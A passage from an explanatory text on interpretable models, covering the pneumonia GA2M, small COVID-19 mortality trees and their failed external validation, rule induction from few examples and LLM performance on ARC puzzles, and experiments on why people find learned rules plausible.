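Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and ten pairs. A reader can plot every term and see how much it raises or lowers the risk. Its AUC on the test patients was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests, which combine many decision trees (0.846). Caruana reports that it was also as accurate as the best of the project's old neural networks, so on these data choosing a readable model no longer meant losing accuracy.

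The new model had learned the asthma pattern too. Its designers say a person can repair the model by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure), the baseline is −2.1, and the patient's other terms cancel out. The predicted risk is then 8.3%. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the risk to 10.9%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 14.2%.

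The number is easy to change, but the right value has to come from medical judgement, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. Since the original pattern is true of hospital patients, a correct edit would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the held-out records, so a developer who judged the edit by that test would undo it.

Caruana warns that leaving asthma out of the data is not a solution either. A model trained without it could recover part of the same pattern from related features, such as wheezing.

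In the GA2M, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana's later account adds heart disease. The researchers suspected the same cause, that these patients receive earlier and more aggressive care, but they called for further investigation before changing the model. The rule learner had produced no rules about these conditions in the 1990s, so reading its output had exposed only part of the problem.

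Some of the curves revealed faults in the records. The heart rate curve had a strange shape, and the researchers found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, the range that includes most healthy adults. The database stored a zero both when a value was normal and when nobody had recorded it, and 91% of patients had a zero for heart rate.

The jumps in predicted risk at ages 67 and 86 were harder to interpret. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first may occur because retirement changes people's activity and health insurance, and the second because doctors treat patients over 85 differently. But they say the second jump may be an artefact, and they warn that when a model is readable, people are tempted to interpret its patterns as causes.

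### A small tree for COVID-19

The COVID-19 tree had just three questions. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, derived it from the blood samples of 485 patients in the region of Wuhan, China. It uses lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood; high-sensitivity C-reactive protein (hs-CRP), a sign of inflammation; and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes:

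```
Is LDH below 365 U/L?
   no  → dies
   yes → Is hs-CRP below 41.2 mg/L?
            yes → survives
            no  → Are lymphocytes above 14.7%?
                     yes → survives
                     no  → dies
```

Yan and colleagues reported that the three tests could predict death or survival more than ten days ahead with over 90% accuracy, and suggested using the rule to prioritize patients. According to Asian Scientist's *These Three Biomarkers May Predict COVID-19 Death Risk*, they called it "a simple and intuitive clinical test" and said any hospital could collect the three measurements. They also said the procedure would need repeating as more data became available.

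The paper uses medical knowledge to support the tree. High LDH is a sign of tissue breakdown in various diseases, including pneumonia, so it makes sense that patients with high LDH were more likely to die. This is a good reason to believe that LDH is connected with severe illness, but not that 365 is the right threshold, that the tree works at admission, or that it will be as accurate in another hospital. A doctor could agree with every question in the tree without knowing how often its answers would be wrong.

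The original test was also small. The team selected the three blood tests using 375 patients and tested the finished tree on another 110, of whom 13 died. The tree's reported 97% accuracy corresponds to about three errors. Predicting that everyone would survive would have been correct for about 88% of the same patients.

With so few deaths, a tree's accuracy depends heavily on chance. Across 1,000 trees trained on different random parts of the original data with the same three blood tests, the share of test patients predicted to die who actually died ranges from 52% to 81%, and the share of deaths detected ranges from 62% to 100%. Even with blood taken one day before the outcome, some trees miss a third of the samples from patients who died. All these trees use LDH, hs-CRP and lymphocytes, so the medical argument supports the worst of them about as well as the best.

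### Tests on other patients

Other researchers soon tried external validation, which means testing a finished model on cases from a source that wasn't used to build it. Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues tested the tree on Dutch patients in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*. It failed, according to Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022) in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*. Barish and colleagues in the United States and Dupuis and colleagues in intensive care also found it of limited use.

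In *Validation and refinement of two interpretable models for coronavirus disease 2019*, Chang, Jia and colleagues (2023) applied the tree to 944 patients from three hospitals in Wuhan, the city where the tree was developed. Of these patients, 79 died. The researchers tested the tree on each patient's last blood results before discharge or death, and separately on the first results after admission.

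| Blood results | Overall accuracy | Deaths detected | Survivors wrongly predicted to die | Share of "dies" predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last before discharge or death | 94.7% | 73 of 79 | 44 of 865 | 62% |
| First after admission | 83.6% | 69 of 79 | 145 of 865 | 32% |

Predicting that all 944 patients would survive would have been 91.6% accurate. That prediction requires no blood tests, and it would have been more accurate than using the tree at admission.

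But overall accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was in the pneumonia project. At admission, the tree picked out 214 patients, including 69 of the 79 who later died. Deaths came an average of 13.5 days after admission, so the claim of an early warning has some support. A hospital could reasonably use such a list to decide whom to watch closely, but using it to decide whose treatment is hopeless would be indefensible, because two out of three patients on the list survived.

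Even these results may be too favourable. Many records lacked some test results, and Chang and colleagues describe filling the gaps with separate averages for patients who died and patients who survived. A doctor at admission does not know whether a patient will survive, so the filled-in values may have contained information about the outcome that would not be available in practice.

### Why the tree did worse

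The tree's errors have several causes that are easy to confuse, and they call for different remedies.

The tree came mainly from patients' last blood samples. By then, dying patients may already have failing organs and those about to go home have largely recovered, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. Chang and colleagues object that such a late prediction leaves doctors no time to change the outcome. In their data, switching from last samples to first ones raised the number of survivors whom the tree wrongly predicted would die from 44 to 145. These were the same patients, so neither the choice of hospital nor the death rate can explain the difference.

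**The death rate.** In the data that produced the tree, 46.4% of patients died, compared with 8.4% in Chang and colleagues' data. This matters even if the tree is equally good at recognising dying patients in both places. Let *r* be the share of deaths it detects, *f* the share of survivors it wrongly expects to die, and π the death rate. The share of its "dies" predictions that are right is then

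rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Using Chang and colleagues' values for *r* and *f* and changing only the death rate gives:

| Blood results | If 46.4% of patients die | If 8.4% of patients die |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 94% | 62% |
| First | 82% | 32% |

The death rate therefore reduces the reliability of these predictions more than the timing does, but the two together reduce it much more than either alone. A prediction of death that would be right 94% of the time under the original conditions is right only 32% of the time when made at admission in an ordinary mix of patients.

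**The mix of patients.** Hospitals also differ in how ill their survivors are. Chang and colleagues infer from the high death rate that the original data came mostly from severe cases, and they found that all three blood measurements were distributed differently among their own patients. Some of the patients whose deaths a retrained version of the tree wrongly predicted had arrived seriously ill and then recovered under treatment. As with asthma, good care can prevent deaths among patients who look high-risk.

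Masvekar and colleagues provide evidence that the mix of patients matters even where many die. They built a logistic regression model from nearly the same three blood measurements, plus age and gender. Its AUC was 0.91 on the 30 patients used to build it, but only 0.60 on 62 critically ill Italian patients, with an uncertainty range that included 0.5. Of those 62, 24 died, a rate not far below that in the original Wuhan data, and AUC does not depend on the death rate anyway. The result is suggestive at best, since a model with five features built from 30 patients could easily have failed through overfitting alone. But it also has a plausible medical explanation, because many critically ill patients who survive also have abnormal blood tests.

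Chang and colleagues built a tree from their own patients, and its threshold for LDH was 481 U/L, well above the Wuhan tree's 365. Laboratories also differ in what they count as normal. Masvekar and colleagues give 280 U/L as the upper limit for healthy people, while a hospital in northern Italy gives 378, which is above the level at which the Wuhan tree predicts death.

*Machine learning, whole genome sequencing, and Mendelian randomization* (Lantieri, Croci and colleagues, 2026) reports blood results from that Italian hospital for 44 people with COVID-19 so mild that none of them needed a hospital bed. Their median LDH was 386 U/L, above the Wuhan tree's first threshold of 365, so the tree would have predicted death for at least half of them. A reader who did not know the local laboratory's normal range could not detect this problem from the tree, because 365 looks as reasonable as 481.

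### What retraining changed

Chang and colleagues recommend retraining such models on local data. They split their 944 patients in half, built a new tree from one half and tested it on the other, which included 40 deaths. The new tree used LDH and urea, a measure of kidney function. They then adjusted it by hand and added a question about lymphocytes.

| Tree | Overall accuracy | Deaths detected | Survivors wrongly predicted to die |
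|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3% | 35 of 40 | 69 of 432 |
| Retrained | 93.2% | 20 of 40 | 12 of 432 |
| Adjusted by hand | 94.3% | 23 of 40 | 10 of 432 |

Chang and colleagues present the higher accuracy as an improvement, but the retrained tree missed half of the deaths, whereas the original missed five. The retrained tree made 57 fewer false alarms but missed 15 more deaths, so the original is better for anyone who considers a missed death at least four times as bad as a false alarm. The pneumonia researchers had considered ratios of up to 80.

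Another weakness of the adjusted tree is that the test patients influenced its design. While adjusting it, Chang and colleagues noticed that a more detailed version made more errors on the test half, so they simplified the tree. The figure of 94.3% is therefore no longer an independent measurement.

### A COVID-19 tree from 2026

Researchers still publish small decision trees without testing them on patients from elsewhere. In a paper published in May 2026, Lantieri and colleagues built one to tell severe COVID-19 from mild as part of a larger genetic study. They chose a tree because doctors can easily apply its rules and limiting its depth helps prevent overfitting, which in their view makes the approach "overall trustworthy". They had complete blood results for 143 patients and no external cohort, so they split the 143 into 100 for training and 43 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times.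 On average, the trees classified about 88% of the test patients correctly, while calling everyone severe would have been right for about 69%.

Unlike the Wuhan team's single tree, this procedure protects against a lucky split. But the choice of patients probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The 99 severe patients had all needed help with breathing, and the 44 mild ones had hardly any symptoms. The study included nobody in between, where a doctor would most need advice.

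Timing is also a problem. For 39 of the severe patients, the blood results date from up to a week after the emergency visit, when the illness may already have worsened. Lantieri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell whether a high level of C-reactive protein (CRP) predicts severe disease or results from it.

Their trees always tested CRP first, with an average threshold of 2.18 mg/dL over 5,000 splits and a 95% interval of 2.13 to 2.24. The interval is narrow, but its width depends on the number of splits, which the researchers could increase without adding any patients. The individual thresholds also formed two clusters, one around 1.7 and a smaller one around 4.0, so the published average doesn't represent either cluster.

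Lantieri and colleagues note that the Wuhan tree's CRP threshold, 4.12 in their units, is close to their upper cluster. They suggest that future work could combine the two results into one rule, in which the disease is mild below 2.18, severe but without increased mortality from 2.18 to 4.12, and severe with a 50% probability of death from 4.12 upwards.

The combined rule is even easier to read than either tree, but it takes the Wuhan threshold out of context. The Wuhan tree uses CRP only for patients whose LDH is below 365, and a high CRP leads to another question, about lymphocytes. For a patient with a CRP of 1 mg/dL and an LDH of 700 U/L, the Wuhan tree would predict "dies" and the combined rule would predict "mild". A 50% probability of death calculated from data in which 46% of patients died also can't be applied directly to a hospital where 8% do.

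## Programs and verbal rules induced from a few examples

The medical rules came from the records of hundreds or thousands of patients. Some learners have to work out a program, or a rule in plain words, from only three or four examples. These examples are usually free of errors, but they are so few that many different rules fit them all.

### The last element or the largest

Suppose a user wants a program that takes a list of numbers and returns one of them, and supplies three examples:

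| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [1, 3, 4] | 4 |
| [2, 5] | 5 |
| [0, 6, 7, 9] | 9 |

"Return the last element" fits all three examples. So does "return the largest element", because the lists happen to be in ascending order. The two programs give different outputs for [9, 2, 5], where the last element is 5 and the largest is 9. Stranger programs also fit the examples, such as "return the last element, or 0 if the list has more than four elements".

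More examples help only if they distinguish between the candidate programs. A thousand more ascending lists would eliminate many of the stranger programs but would never separate "last" from "largest", while a single list whose largest element isn't last would. The choice between the two makes no difference if the program will only ever receive ascending lists, but if it will also receive unsorted ones, the statistical guarantee for short rules no longer applies.

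The learner still has to return something. In a logic-program learner, the choice depends on the background predicates, which are relations that the designer has already defined, and on the preference for short programs. Let f(A,B) mean that the program returns B when it receives the list A. Then f([2,5],5) is a positive example and f([2,5],2) is a negative one. If the designer has defined both `last` and `largest`, either of these one-line programs will do:

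```
f(A,B) :- last(A,B).

f(A,B) :- largest(A,B).
```

They are equally short, so the learner may return whichever it tries first.

Now suppose the designer has defined only four simpler relations: `head` (the first element of a list), `tail` (the list without its first element), `empty`, and `at_least`, which compares two numbers. The learner can build "last" from these by recursion, which means that the program applies itself to a shorter list:

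```
f(A,B) :- head(A,B), tail(A,C), empty(C).
f(A,B) :- tail(A,C), f(C,B).
```

If nothing follows the first element, the program returns that element. Otherwise it drops the first element and starts again with the rest. This takes five conditions. "Largest" also has to compare elements, and a straightforward version takes eleven:

```
f(A,B) :- head(A,B), tail(A,C), empty(C).
f(A,B) :- head(A,B), tail(A,C), f(C,D), at_least(B,D).
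f(A,B) :- head(A,D), tail(A,C), f(C,B), at_least(B,D).
```

The same three examples can therefore lead to different programs:

| Background predicates | Conditions for "last" | Conditions for "largest" | Shorter program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `last`, `largest` | 1 | 1 | neither |
| `head`, `tail`, `empty`, `at_least` | 5 | 11 | "last" |
| `head`, `tail`, `empty`, `largest` | 5 | 1 | "largest" |

Someone who reads only the rule "f(A,B) :- largest(A,B)" cannot tell that "last" fitted the examples equally well. Nor can they tell that a rule using "last" needed more conditions only because the designer had not defined "last" in advance.

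### Programs for grid puzzles

A well-known test of this kind of learning is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle usually has two to five examples, each showing a coloured grid before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a test grid. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

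*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) treats ARC as programming by example, in which the learner looks for a program f such that f(x) = y for every training pair (x, y). In its system, SOAR, a language model writes 3,000 Python programs for a puzzle and then makes 3,000 attempts to improve them. SOAR chooses the test output by a weighted vote, giving more weight to programs that reproduce more of the training pairs. With five models combined, SOAR solved 52% of 400 public test puzzles. In another 5%, at least one program produced the right output but the vote chose wrong ones.

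Some of SOAR's programs simply stored the answers. One of them, slightly simplified, worked like this:

```
if the grid is 13 by 13, return stored picture A
else if the grid is 17 by 12, return stored picture B
else if the grid is 13 by 18, return stored picture C
else if the grid is 17 by 19, return stored picture D
else return the grid unchanged
```

The stored pictures are outputs copied from the training pairs, so the program is useless for a grid of any other size. Pourcel and colleagues note that such programs are easy to filter out because their code contains their outputs. That filter does not catch programs that compute their outputs by the wrong method. SOAR produced such programs too. When the team chose faulty programs for the model to practise repairing, one of its four categories was programs that got every training pair right but the test output wrong. *Rules, Traces and Routing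 Statistics* (2026) warns that success on the test input matters as much as the number of programs that fit all the training pairs.

In a puzzle about burning candles from *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026), some programs fitted every training example but deleted parts of the candles in the test grid. The right rule was to shorten each candle by a fixed number of cells, but the faulty programs reproduced the training pictures in some other way.

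The choice of a "right" rule is sometimes partly a matter of convention. Chen and colleagues describe a clock puzzle in which "rotate the pointer on the right dial by 90°" and "rotate the hour hand by 90°" may both fit all the examples. They prefer the hour-hand rule because people find it more natural, but a learner that chose the other rule would have made no logical mistake.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how often wrong answers to ARC puzzles come from rules that fit all of a puzzle's training pairs. They collected wrong answers from people and from language models. For each one, another language model edited a correct program for the puzzle, and the team kept the edited versions that produced the same wrong answer. They then ran these programs on the training pairs. Programs that fitted every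 pair accounted for 1.7% of the people's wrong answers that the method could reproduce, and for 6.7% of those from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B.

These two percentages come from different sets of puzzles, so they do not show that the model makes this mistake four times as often as people. They are also shares of errors, not the chance that a program fitting every pair will fail. The edited programs stay close to the correct one, so the method probably misses wrong rules that work quite differently.

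For a fairer comparison between models on the same 56 puzzles, the figure was 3.0% for GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort, a much less accurate configuration than Qwen3.5-27B. Qwen3.5-27B made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were consistent with all the evidence it had seen.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues tested whether models that solve such puzzles find the rules the designers intended (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025, since revised). They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". It has 480 tasks, with ten puzzles per concept and three test inputs per puzzle.

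The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which now have successors. Each model had one attempt at each task and had to give an output grid and a rule in words. In the main comparison, the models received the grids as digits, each standing for a colour, and could run Python code. The data on people came from an earlier study in which online participants saw the grids as pictures.

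The researchers classified the rules by hand, with one person classifying each rule and another reviewing the decision. A correct-intended rule captured the designers' concept, a correct-unintended rule worked on all the demonstrations without capturing it, and an incorrect rule failed on the demonstrations. Four raters also independently classified 192 of the rules. On average, two raters agreed on 84.8% of them, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70. This level of agreement is enough to detect large differences, but a gap of a few percentage points could come from the raters' judgement.

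In one puzzle, the correct answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule began "Find all values that appear with the minimum frequency in the input grid", then sorted those values and returned the second smallest. The rule fitted the demonstrations and gave the right test output. In a made-up row with the colour codes 2, 5 and 7, for example, 5 is both in the middle and the second smallest, the same coincidence as with the ascending lists. If the row were 7, 2, 5, the colour in the middle would be 2, but Claude's rule would still return 5.

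The table shows how many answers were correct and what kinds of rules came with them:

| Solver | Answers correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Rule not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

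The last four columns are percentages of the correct answers. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. An incorrect rule can still give a right answer by luck if the test grid resembles a demonstration on which the rule works.

The figure for people is uncertain because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If those rules were like the others, about 9% of all the rules would be unintended or incorrect. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the share would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That extreme is unlikely, but the true gap between o3 and people could be much smaller than 27% versus 7%. People also saw colours instead of digits, so they could not have used the order of the colour codes. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that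 nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with digits.

The paper's percentages also make it possible to work out how often each kind of rule led to a right answer:

| Model | Right answers from intended rules | Right answers from unintended rules |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 264 of 275 (96%) | 76 of 137 (55%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 210 of 221 (95%) | 57 of 105 (54%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 212 of 276 (77%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

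o3 produced 412 rules that fitted every demonstration, and 72 of them, about one in six, came with a wrong answer. Its grids matched its stated rules in 98% of cases, so most of those errors did not come from misapplying the rule. The figures for Claude are harder to interpret because some of its answers were marked wrong only for their format.

An unintended rule from o3 or Gemini therefore gave the correct output for the test input more than half the time, so one test input is often not enough to show that the rule is wrong. Even three may not be enough. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it. That rule would have worked on all three test inputs, although a shape's position in a stack doesn't depend on how much of its box it fills.

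A model can also state the intended rule and still give the wrong answer. When given the grids as pictures, o3 got only 29.2% of the answers right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks. It often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether a model found the intended rule.

The kind of rule a model states for a task can also change from run to run. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the tasks. The overall percentages were stable, but the rule for a given task fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. One good rule from a model therefore does not guarantee an equally good one if the model is asked again.

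The researchers list other limitations. They did not repeat the rule study with newer models or use the highest reasoning settings, and other prompts might have produced better results. They collected no rules from people who gave wrong answers. They also tested only one collection of puzzles, and the original ARC puzzles may be harder to solve with shortcuts.

Beger and colleagues ran a small experiment on a later model, GPT-5.2, using the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (the original ARC) and ARC-AGI-2 (its harder successor). They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged. Over two runs, accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 22–23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the digits and may have used numerical shortcuts. Unfamiliar symbols could also have made the grids harder to read,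 and the experiment cannot separate these explanations because it did not examine the model's rules.

LeGris and colleagues note that the most capable models now score close to the maximum on ARC. But o3 was already more accurate than people on ConceptARC while using more unintended rules than they did, so a high score alone does not show that a newer model has stopped using such rules.

### Ten test inputs instead of one

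A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. Every puzzle has three examples and ten test inputs. Each puzzle is a program that generates new pairs of grids, so the team could produce many of them.

They tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, and no other model solved all ten in a larger share. A single correct answer would therefore have made the model look successful on most of the puzzles it could not solve consistently.

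The model may have had the right rule for some of the other 77% and made mistakes in applying it. A solver that always knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would get all ten grids right in only 60% of puzzles (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Mondorf and colleagues did not classify verbal rules, so we cannot tell from their results whether a failure came from a wrong rule or from careless application.

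Reviewers checked that every puzzle's examples settled the rule, and corrected the 6.2% of puzzles that were ambiguous or inconsistent. For 69% of the puzzles, the models between them solved all ten inputs, so unsolvable inputs don't explain most of the failures.

In another experiment, they trained a small neural network from scratch on the puzzles' examples. It solved all ten test inputs in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. The second figure is well above that of any of the much larger reasoning models, which had seen only three examples. The researchers suggest that with three examples the network may have learned partial rules or shortcuts. The extra examples presumably ruled out many of these, although they also gave the network more practice at drawing the grids.

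### People's wrong rules

People make mistakes on these puzzles too, and their wrong rules tend to be simpler than the right one. LeGris and colleagues studied wrong answers from 1,387 people, leaving out answers that looked like slips of the mouse. Their edited programs reproduced about half of the remaining answers.

On the half of the puzzles for which people had written the correct programs, the programs that reproduced the wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. Part of this difference comes from the method, which can remove lines but never add any. To measure this effect, the researchers used the same method to reproduce right answers, and those programs were 5% shorter. On the other half of the puzzles, the programs were 24% shorter for wrong answers and 3% shorter for right ones.

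In one puzzle, the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people seem to have coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two examples but not the third. In another puzzle, the correct program tries eight rotations and reflections of a pattern to find the one that matches its surroundings. Some people's answers match a program that always applies the same reflection, which makes 14 lines of the correct program unnecessary.

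Preferring short rules would therefore not have prevented these errors, although it might have excluded Claude's roundabout rule for finding the middle colour. Checking all the examples would have exposed the rightmost-shape rule but not Claude's, which fits them all.

About 21% of the wrong answers that the method reproduced came from programs that fitted some but not all of the training examples. On the puzzles with human-written programs, 41% of these partial rules fitted only the first example or the first few, compared with 17% that fitted only the last ones. This may be because people stop checking once a rule seems good enough. But LeGris and colleagues point out that puzzle designers may also put the simpler examples first, which would produce the same pattern even if people checked in no particular order.

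More than three-quarters of the reproduced answers came from programs that fitted none of the examples. It would be odd for so many people to adopt a rule that fails on every example, so some of these programs may match what people drew without being the rule they had in mind. The evidence that people give oversimplified answers is therefore stronger than the evidence that their thinking is oversimplified.

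Language models showed a similar tendency, and it was stronger at lower reasoning effort. The programs behind GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers were 19% shorter than the comparison programs at high effort and 29% shorter at low effort. LeGris and colleagues suggest that limited resources lead both people and models to simpler rules. But their method can't lengthen a program, so it probably undercounts wrong rules that are more complicated than the right one.

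## What makes a rule seem plausible

A wrong rule does little harm until somebody believes it. Fürnkranz and colleagues separate three properties that bear on whether people accept a model, and define each one by comparing two models:

- A model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases drawn at random from the same task.
- It is more justifiable if it violates fewer of the constraints that follow from what the user already knows.
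- It is more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right.

Suppose a rule predicts that the temperature will rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. It is comprehensible but not justifiable, because it conflicts with what everybody knows about the weather. A rule can also have the first two properties and lack the third. In an earlier study, Paulheim asked people to rate rules that a program had learned about the quality of life in cities, including these two:

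```
if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics, predict high
if records made there ≥ 1 and companies there ≥ 22, predict high
```

People rated the Olympic rule highly and the rule about recording studios and companies poorly, even though anyone with the figures can apply the second rule and it contradicts nothing people know. A city with recording studios and many companies may well be pleasant to live in.

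None of the three definitions requires accuracy, so a rule can have all three properties and be false. According to folklore, a mushroom is safe to eat if slugs have fed on it. This rule is easy to apply, fits the common belief that animals avoid poison, and has convinced many people. But slugs can eat death caps, which kill humans. The COVID-19 tree was a less extreme case because it was easy to use and medically sensible, but unreliable at admission.

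### Five experiments on plausibility

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments on a crowdsourcing website, where 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 2,958 judgments for a few cents each. The rules concerned traffic deaths by country, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms. Most judgments compared two rules, one short and one long, that covered a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate on them. This was one of the pairs:

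```
if the gills are broad, the stalk above the ring is smooth,
   there is one ring and the spore print is brown, predict edible

if the odour is anise, predict edible
```

Participants compared the plausibility of two rules on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. They were told they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct.

The first experiment measured the effect of rule length. The table gives Kendall's τ, a correlation between −1 and 1 that is positive if people tended to prefer longer rules. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.20 means 60% of comparisons between judgments fit that pattern and 40% go against it. The last column comes from the second experiment, which added a test of whether participants understood the word "and".

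| Domain | Rule pairs | Judgments in first experiment | Effect of length | Effect after the test of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not reported |
| Cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not reported |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The values for traffic and films, and for cities after the test, are too close to zero to distinguish from chance. People did not prefer shorter rules in any domain, and they leaned towards longer ones for cities and mushrooms. The number of judgments overstates the evidence for this leaning. The analysis treated each judgment as independent, although only 41 people gave the 184 judgments about cities. The mushroom result is based on ten pairs of rules, so a few odd conditions could have produced much of it.

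The third experiment used the film rules and showed participants each rule's confidence and support. Confidence is the share of matching cases for which the rule's prediction is right, and support measures how many cases the rule is based on. Showing these figures raised the correlation between confidence and plausibility from 0.00 to 0.24. The correlation between support and plausibility stayed slightly negative, at −0.08, and was not statistically significant, so participants took notice of confidence but apparently not of support.

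For the fourth experiment, the researchers collected ratings of how relevant each feature or condition seemed to the outcome. For cities, a rule's plausibility correlated at 0.31 with the relevance of its most relevant condition and at 0.29 with the average relevance of its conditions. For mushrooms, the correlation was 0.27 with the most relevant feature and −0.11 with the average. One convincing condition may therefore be enough to make a rule seem plausible, even if its other conditions look irrelevant. This could also help explain the effect of length, because a longer rule has more chances to include such a condition. The traffic rules showed no effect of relevance. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest this is because the conditions in those rules were mostly regions, which correlate with accidents but do not cause them.

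The fifth experiment tested whether familiarity with a rule's conditions affects how plausible the rule seems. It estimated how well known each condition was from the PageRank of its Wikipedia article, a score that is high for pages with many links from other well-linked pages. Correlations with plausibility were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A well-linked article is only a rough sign that a particular participant had heard of the subject, so familiarity could still matter.

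### Biases that may affect readers of rules

Psychologists have long studied errors that could explain such preferences. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, consider twenty of them and suggest how each might affect people who read learned rules. The original experiments on these errors did not use learned rules, so most of these suggestions are still hypotheses.

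**The conjunction fallacy.** Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked participants whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A common explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller.

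Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people tended to trust rules whose conditions seemed to belong together. For example, a rule might predict a high quality of life for a city that is a European capital of culture and has many book publishers. This would seem plausible because both conditions match people's image of a cultured city. If newly founded airlines replaced the publishers, the rule would seem less plausible, regardless of its accuracy.

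Some people may misread "and". In a study by Hertwig and colleagues, about a quarter of participants took "bank tellers and feminists" to include everyone in either group. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually makes the rule cover fewer. The second experiment therefore included test questions in which one rule had conditions that could not both be true. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. But the new questions also raised the share of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. The remaining participants may have been more careful in general, which could also explain why the preference weakened.

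**Neglect of sample size.** Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of the babies born were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small one, and most thought size made no difference. The chance of such a day is about 17% with ten births a day, but under 2% with 100.

The third experiment contained a pair of film rules with the same problem:

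```
if the film is in English, predict a bad rating
   (right for 518 of 995 films, or 52%)
if the film is in English and came out in 2010, predict a bad rating
   (right for 29 of 55 films, or 53%)
```

The second rule has the higher confidence, but its 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points, compared with three for the first. Small samples are especially misleading after a search through many rules, because some rule is then more likely to fit by chance. Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving a margin of error and the number of cases, rather than a percentage of the data set.

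**Recognition.** When people recognize only one of two things, they often assume it ranks higher on whatever they are judging. Goldstein and Gigerenzer asked participants which of two cities had more inhabitants. When participants had heard of only one, the typical participant chose it 93% of the time. This guess is often sensible because large cities are in the news more, but it fails for Chongqing, which is far larger than Hong Kong but less well known in the West.

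A rule about Olympic host cities may likewise seem more plausible because people recognise the term, while a rule about "imperial free cities", a condition that also appeared in the experiments, may seem less plausible because they don't. Recognition can sway experts too. Kliegr and colleagues point out that data sets often contain features whose names experts recognise without knowing exactly what they measure.

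A wrong rule can seem plausible when people look only for cases that confirm what they already believe. In psychologist Peter Wason's task, participants see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. The experimenter tells them whether each new sequence they propose fits. Many people guess something like "even numbers that go up by two" and try sequences such as 8, 10, 12, which always fit. The actual rule is "ascending numbers", so to discover their mistake they need to try a sequence that breaks their own rule but fits the actual one, such as 1, 2, 3.

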